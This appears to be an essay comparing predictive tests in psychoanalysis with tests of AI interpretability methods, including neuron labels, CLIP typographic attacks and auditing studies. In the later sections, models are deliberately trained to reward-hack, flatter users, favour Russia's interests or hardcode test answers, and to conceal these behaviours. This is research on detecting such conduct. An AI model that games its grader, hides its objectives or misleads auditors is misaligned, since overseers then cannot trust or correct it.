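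Joseph Weiss and Harold Sampson, who led a research group at Mount Zion Hospital in San Francisco, went further by deriving opposite predictions from two psychoanalytic theories. In their own theory, patients hold harmful unconscious beliefs, for instance that becoming independent will hurt their parents. Patients unconsciously test these beliefs on the analyst. If the analyst passes the test, say by not being hurt, the patient should relax and become bolder. In the rival theory, which the group took from Freud's early writings, patients try to get the analyst to satisfy unconscious wishes. If the analyst calmly declines, this frustrates the wish, and the patient should become tenser.

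Weiss and Sampson's best-known study used transcripts of the first 100 sessions with a patient called Mrs C, whose analyst had no part in developing their theory. One set of judges picked out several dozen moments at which she seemed to be testing the analyst, and others rated how well the analyst's response passed the test. Further judges, who didn't see the response, rated short stretches of her speech from before and after it. She tended to become bolder and more relaxed after the analyst passed a test, as Weiss and Sampson had predicted. In a later study of three brief therapies, patients became more involved after interpretations that fitted the group's account of their unconscious plans. It seemed not to matter whether an interpretation concerned the patient's relationship with the therapist.

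This is some of the best evidence psychoanalysts have produced, but it comes from very few patients, and judges who shared the group's theory decided what counted as a test. The results could also be forecast from behaviour alone, because most people relax when they have challenged someone and the other person stays calm and friendly. The results therefore count more clearly against the frustration theory than in favour of unconscious plans. It would have helped to have people with no psychoanalytic training rate the analyst's tact, and then to check whether "passing the test" predicted anything beyond those ratings.

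Shevrin's experiments on phobias had better comparisons. Clinicians interviewed people with social phobia, and analysts used the interviews to choose words for each person's supposed unconscious conflict and other words for the conscious symptom. The experimenters added ordinary emotional words as a control. They flashed the words either for about a thousandth of a second or for long enough to read, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Shevrin attributes the difference between seen and unseen words to some defence that intervenes when people can see the conflict words. In a further study of ten people, published in 2013, he and his colleagues found that a conflict word flashed too briefly to see, just before a symptom word, changed a brain rhythm that they associate with inhibition. The conflict word had no such effect when it was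 visible or when a control word followed.

An ordinary reader of the interviews would probably not have predicted that pattern. The symptom words are also a useful control, since they were just as personal. But ten people is a small sample, and recordings of brain activity can be analysed in many ways. The study also lacked a comparison with words that non-analysts had chosen from the same interviews. If those words worked equally well, the analysts' theory of the conflict would have contributed nothing to the prediction.

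### Labels that should predict activations

The least demanding prediction about a network concerns what one part will do inside it, rather than how the whole model will behave. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for each neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the label to predict how active the neuron would be at each word of some test passages. Each label's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The paper scored labels for all 307,200 neurons, and about 1,700 scored 0.8 or more.

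OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on how the neurons responded to them. This is a sensible way to improve a label, but a counterexample used to revise it is no longer use-novel, so the revised label has to be tested on new text.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the high-scoring labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They wrote sentences containing things each label covered, and searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron. The neurons responded to only 64% of the things their labels covered, and half of what they responded to fell outside the labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

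How can a label like this score above 0.8? The original test used ten passages, five of which contained the neuron's strongest activations and five of which were random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label says "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

99.5% of the time, none of the random passages test the false half of the label. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) adds that choices in how such pipelines are set up account for most of the variation in the scores.

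Huang and colleagues trained a small probe to recognise a label's concept from one neuron or several, and compared labelled neurons with random ones. They scored the probe with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. With one correctly labelled neuron the probe scored 0.60, against 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons whose labels matched the concept it scored 0.73, against 0.69 for 16 random neurons. A label therefore gives some information about its own neuron but is nearly useless for picking a group. The researchers also swapped a neuron's activation between inputs, and found no good evidence that the labelled neurons caused the behaviour their labels would suggest.

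### From a neuron to a mistake

A harder task is to use a network's internals to devise an input that will fool it. In 2021, OpenAI researchers studying CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, found neurons that responded to both a thing and its written name. One neuron was active on piggy banks and on strings of dollar signs. If CLIP used that neuron to recognise piggy banks, adding dollar signs to a picture of something else should make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The researchers wrote dollar signs across a picture of a poodle, and CLIP classified it as a piggy bank. It also classified an apple with a paper label saying "iPod" as an iPod.

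The iPod trick is the more famous of these typographic attacks, but it is weaker evidence than the dollar signs. CLIP was trained on captioned images, and its developers already knew that it could recognise text in images, so someone with no access to its neurons might well have tried a paper label, while fewer people would have thought of dollar signs.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, mention a more recent success of the same kind, in which researchers used a language model's attention patterns to construct a "visual illusion" that made the model fail in a specific way. In their own study, they investigated the more general question of whether a model's internals on familiar data can be used to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar kind of data.

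Researchers trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answer on every training string. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so their answers there gave almost no evidence of which rule they had learned. The researchers then tested them on strings like ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested. Some networks accepted nearly all such strings and others rejected most of them.

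Some attention heads seemed to track where a string breaks the nesting rule, and their patterns were visible on familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head.

Someone who didn't look inside the networks could have predicted their behaviour from their training settings, but not from their answers. A forecast based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and a setting that keeps the weights small scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A forecast based on examining the heads scored 0.85. The researchers then left out every network with a particular combination of settings and tested the forecasts on those networks. The forecast from settings fell to 0.54, while the forecast from the heads still scored 0.73.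 Looking inside a network therefore has a real advantage, but only when the network was trained in a way that nobody had tried before.

The researchers then removed the attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. This weakened the nesting rule in networks with one type of head, as expected, but strengthened it in networks with the other type, even though those heads had predicted the rule about as well as the first type. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turned English statements into questions, a similar head predicted which grammatical rule a network would follow, but removing the head changed almost nothing.

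A prediction can be use-novel and beat a reasonable baseline even when the obvious causal explanation for it is false. A falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. Li and colleagues cite other work, on language models, in which features with a causal role predicted errors on unfamiliar data better than features without one. Predictive and causal evidence therefore often agree, but neither can replace the other.

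### Finding something that somebody planted

Researchers can also plant a rule in a model and test whether it can be discovered. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 copies of a small language model. Each copy learned to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule that used one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. A forecasting system built from language models was given ten of each copy's decisions and had to predict the other 90. Some copies had also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and others to give a confident false explanation.

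| What the forecaster had | Accuracy, no explanation training | Accuracy, truthful copies | Accuracy, misleading copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The same, plus the copy's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| The same, plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| The same, plus a traced circuit | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The same, plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
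| Ten decisions, and the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact in the prompt contributed to the answer, was the only internal method in the table that clearly helped. Asking the model works better if its explanation of its behaviour is truthful. Zhong and colleagues warn that many evaluations never make this comparison, so a method can get credit for finding something that could have been learned by asking.

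The method in the last row needs no access to the model's internals. An ordinary program takes a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples. On the misleading copies it does almost as well as relevance patching. It has an unfair advantage, because it was built to look for the right sort of rule, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know. Still, its result shows that part of the gain over "ten decisions" can come from reasoning better about the same ten decisions.

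Auditing exercises are harder because the investigators aren't told what they are trying to predict. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue high scores from the system grading its answers, even by exploiting that system's mistakes, and to hide this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the training examined the model for anything worrying. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

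The fourth team had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so the contest can't show which lack contributed more to its failure. Only one team was in that position, and it may just have been unlucky.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the exercise many times. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was correct. Using only chat, it found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. This tool had another model write many different openings for the audited model to continue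 as plain text.

Tools that used internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on the models trained hardest not to confess. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, adding a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, but the text-continuation tool did better, finding the same bias in 15.

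The agent also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have done more with the same features, so these results depend on both the autoencoder and the agent using it.

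### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* suggests why tools that had found planted behaviours did not help with ordinary ones. Planted secrets tend to show up in the activations as out-of-place ideas, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so finding it in the activations tells the investigator little.

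The forecasts in that paper were about edits to real prompts. For example, answers from Gemma, an open model from Google, repeatedly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the function returned numbers from 2 to 11. One forecast was about whether this error would persist if the function's inputs were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The change reduced the error from 26 answers in 30 to 1. An AI forecaster judged 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma. It scored 0.814 with the transcript alone, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the three internal tools. The score of a different forecaster, Gemini, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used natural language autoencoders.

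In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the instructions for another tool, where it was the default value. The forecaster that read only the transcript identified this source. The forecaster given the autoencoder's descriptions concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity, because the descriptions were full of references to famous streamers and xQc is one. The researchers checked 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour, and the descriptions stated the cause outright in only three.

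The paper also applies the behaviour-only baseline to four odd behaviours that Anthropic's researchers had already explained using natural language autoencoders, including Claude's Russian replies to English messages. Older Claude models received a description of each behaviour, without the cause, and were asked for five guesses. For the Russian replies, Claude Opus 4.1 put faulty training data first in nine of ten tries, and Opus 4.5 did so in three of ten. For all four behaviours, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

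This makes finding the Russian examples weaker evidence for the autoencoder than it first appeared. The original discovery still stands, since the faulty training examples were really there. But the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers and could have given hints without meaning to, and someone with a list of five guesses would still have to decide which to check first.

### After a forecast fails

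Freud thought the mother's account still supported his broader claim that the patient had long been furious with his father, and he was surprised that it didn't impress the patient more. On Glymour's reading, the failed prediction helped move Freud towards the view that a childhood fantasy could do the same damage as a real event. He may have been right, but the change made the theory much harder to test, because a mother can remember whether her son was beaten for masturbating but can't know what he imagined.

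*Would this change your answer?* reports a failed attempt to rescue its tools. The researchers varied how often the forecaster could use a tool and how much it saw each time, tried other forecasters, and had an AI agent spend a night trying to improve the instructions. None of these settings worked. If one had, they would have needed new claims to confirm it. The paper suggests several reasons for the failure. The activations may not contain the causal link at all, in which case researchers would have to study the weights or circuits. Or the link may be there but the tools may not reveal it, in which case training them on thousands of these edits should help, which researchers can test.

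Li and colleagues responded differently to their surprising result. They guess that the heads working against the nesting rule are either a side effect of learning it or a part that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings, and they leave the question open. They also argue that a prediction can be valuable even if the explanation behind it is wrong. This is reasonable for someone who only wants a warning that a network will behave differently on new data. But an engineer who assumed that these heads implemented the nesting rule, and strengthened them to make the network follow it more reliably, could easily have the opposite effect.
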